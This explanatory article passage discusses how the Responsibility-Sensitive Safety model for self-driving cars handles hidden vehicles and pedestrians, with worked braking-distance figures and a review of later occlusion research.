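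Speed limits for hidden traffic also apply to sideways movement. In another example in the paper, a car passes a parked bus while a second car, hidden by the bus, moves over towards the same lane. The hidden car may have started moving over at a safe distance, but out of sight. The passing car is allowed to assume that hidden vehicles move sideways only slowly, so it doesn't have to slow down much for every bus.

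### A stopped vehicle hidden by the car ahead

Speed limits do not help when the hidden vehicle is stationary. Suppose a car follows another on a motorway at a safe distance. The front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a vehicle stopped in the lane. The following car may not have room to stop, and another car beside it may prevent it from swerving.

The 2017 paper considers requiring drivers to always allow for a stopped vehicle. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with braking at 10 m/s², the braking distance is 45 metres, which a car covers in 1.5 seconds at that speed. The paper rejects this requirement because motorway drivers commonly keep much shorter gaps.

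The paper's figure leaves out the response time, and including it strengthens the argument. With a response time of 1 second and a_max,accel of 2 m/s², the stopping distance is 82 metres. Following a car that can brake equally hard needs a gap of only 37 metres, so requiring the full stopping distance would more than double the distance between cars.

Instead, the paper defines a second kind of unreasonable situation, one that two road users could not have reached if both had always responded properly. If the front car had kept its distance from the stopped vehicle, it would have started braking much earlier. A driver who sees it still travelling at 30 m/s may therefore assume that nothing is stopped just ahead of it.

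The assumption is reasonable, but it can be badly wrong. If a car is following 37 metres behind another car of ordinary length, and the car ahead swerves just short of the stopped vehicle, the following car has about 42 metres left. If it held its speed for one second and then braked at 10 m/s², it would hit the vehicle at about 26 m/s, or 93 km/h. The following car must respond as soon as the vehicle comes into view, and take evasive action if it can. If evasive action is impossible, the result may be a crash for which RSS holds nobody responsible.

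### A child behind a parked car

Version 6 covers hidden pedestrians in one sentence, which allows the car to assume that they will not step into its path. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth common-sense rule, whose standard example is a child behind a parked car. It also differs from what Mobileye tells the public. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) opens with a driver who has right of way but keeps a foot over the brake pedal, and so avoids a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

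An earlier version of the paper argues that a stricter rule would make self-driving cars too defensive. In its example, a child runs into the street at 10 km/h from between parked cars, and the self-driving car's camera detects the child only when the car is 0.3 metres away, measured along the street. Even at 1 m/s, the car needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. The paper concludes that the car would have to drive below 1 m/s, even when it is five metres to the side of the parked cars.

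This argument uses the mistaken figure of 15 metres for the child's stopping distance. Because 15 metres is more than the width of the street, the paper assumes that the child can't stop in time and that the car must. With the corrected figure of about 5 metres, a car farther than that to the child's side could rely on the child to stop. The conclusion still holds on most residential streets, where traffic passes within a metre or two of parked cars, but not on very wide ones.

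The same version offers a compromise for residential streets. The car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it does not accelerate after the pedestrian comes into view, brakes at a_min,brake or harder once the response time is over, and has a lower average speed than the pedestrian between that first view and the collision.

A lemma turns these conditions into a speed limit. For a car with response time ρ that passes a hidden spot at a sideways distance x, the highest permitted constant speed is:

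v_max = a_min,brake × (−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x / a_min,brake))

Under this formula, the car's stopping distance must not exceed its sideways distance from the hidden spot. With a response time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s², a car two metres from the parked cars may drive at up to 1.7 m/s (6 km/h), and one five metres away at up to 3.5 m/s (13 km/h). A collision is still possible at these speeds, but a severe one is unlikely. People usually drive much faster than this on residential streets.

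Mobileye kept the compromise in its 2018 guide to typical crashes, but version 6 of the paper, from the same year, replaced it with the assumption that hidden pedestrians will stay put. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) write that the two documents seem to contradict each other. Both describe slowing down for every possible pedestrian as too defensive, yet the guide's conditions may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas.

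Version 6 still allows for more caution, because its limits for hidden road users depend on the place. A regulator could set limits that assume children may run out near a school and that nobody will step out beside a fast road. But the paper gives no such values, and its blanket assumption about hidden pedestrians makes no exception for children. Graubohm and colleagues point out that German law does make one, since drivers may trust pedestrians to obey traffic rules only if they are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement.

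Later researchers have tried to manage the risk while slowing the car less drastically. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (2022), by Gassmann, Dey and colleagues at Intel Labs, presented a system in which RSS monitors the car's planning on a separate channel. Their later paper, *Application of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in areas with limited visibility* (2024), weighs safety against practicality, according to Lin and colleagues.

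*Occlusion-Aware Path Planning for Collision Avoidance* (2023) describes a planner that steers by virtual forces pushing the car away from obstacles. When a hidden car suddenly appears, this force can be too strong, so the planner labels obstacles that emerge from blind areas and adjusts the force within RSS limits. In *Toward Safer Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich describe a planner that estimates how likely a collision with a hidden pedestrian is and how much harm it would do, so it can respond to a small risk without treating the collision as certain or impossible.

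Graubohm and colleagues simulated how slowing down enough to stop for hidden pedestrians affects a car's speed and journey time. They assumed that a pedestrian walks out at 1.6 m/s and that the car responds in one second and brakes at 6.5 m/s². On a road with a 50 km/h limit, a car passing one metre from a large parked camper van had to begin slowing about 20 metres before it and briefly drop below 1 m/s. On a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and three camper vans, the journey took 29.1 seconds instead of 16.8. Under the worst assumptions, with black ice and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds.

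Even the 29-second journey would not prevent every collision, since children can run much faster than 1.6 m/s and winter roads can reduce braking to below 1 m/s². Passing farther from parked vehicles helps most, and sensors at the front corners of the car can detect what is behind an obstruction sooner than sensors on the roof or windscreen. Where there is no space to move over, Graubohm and colleagues see two alternatives to very slow traffic. Cities could redesign streets so that nobody can step out from a hidden spot right next to moving cars, or the public could accept that some of these collisions will continue. They want a public debate to settle this because they think developers should not decide alone which collisions their cars do not have to avoid.
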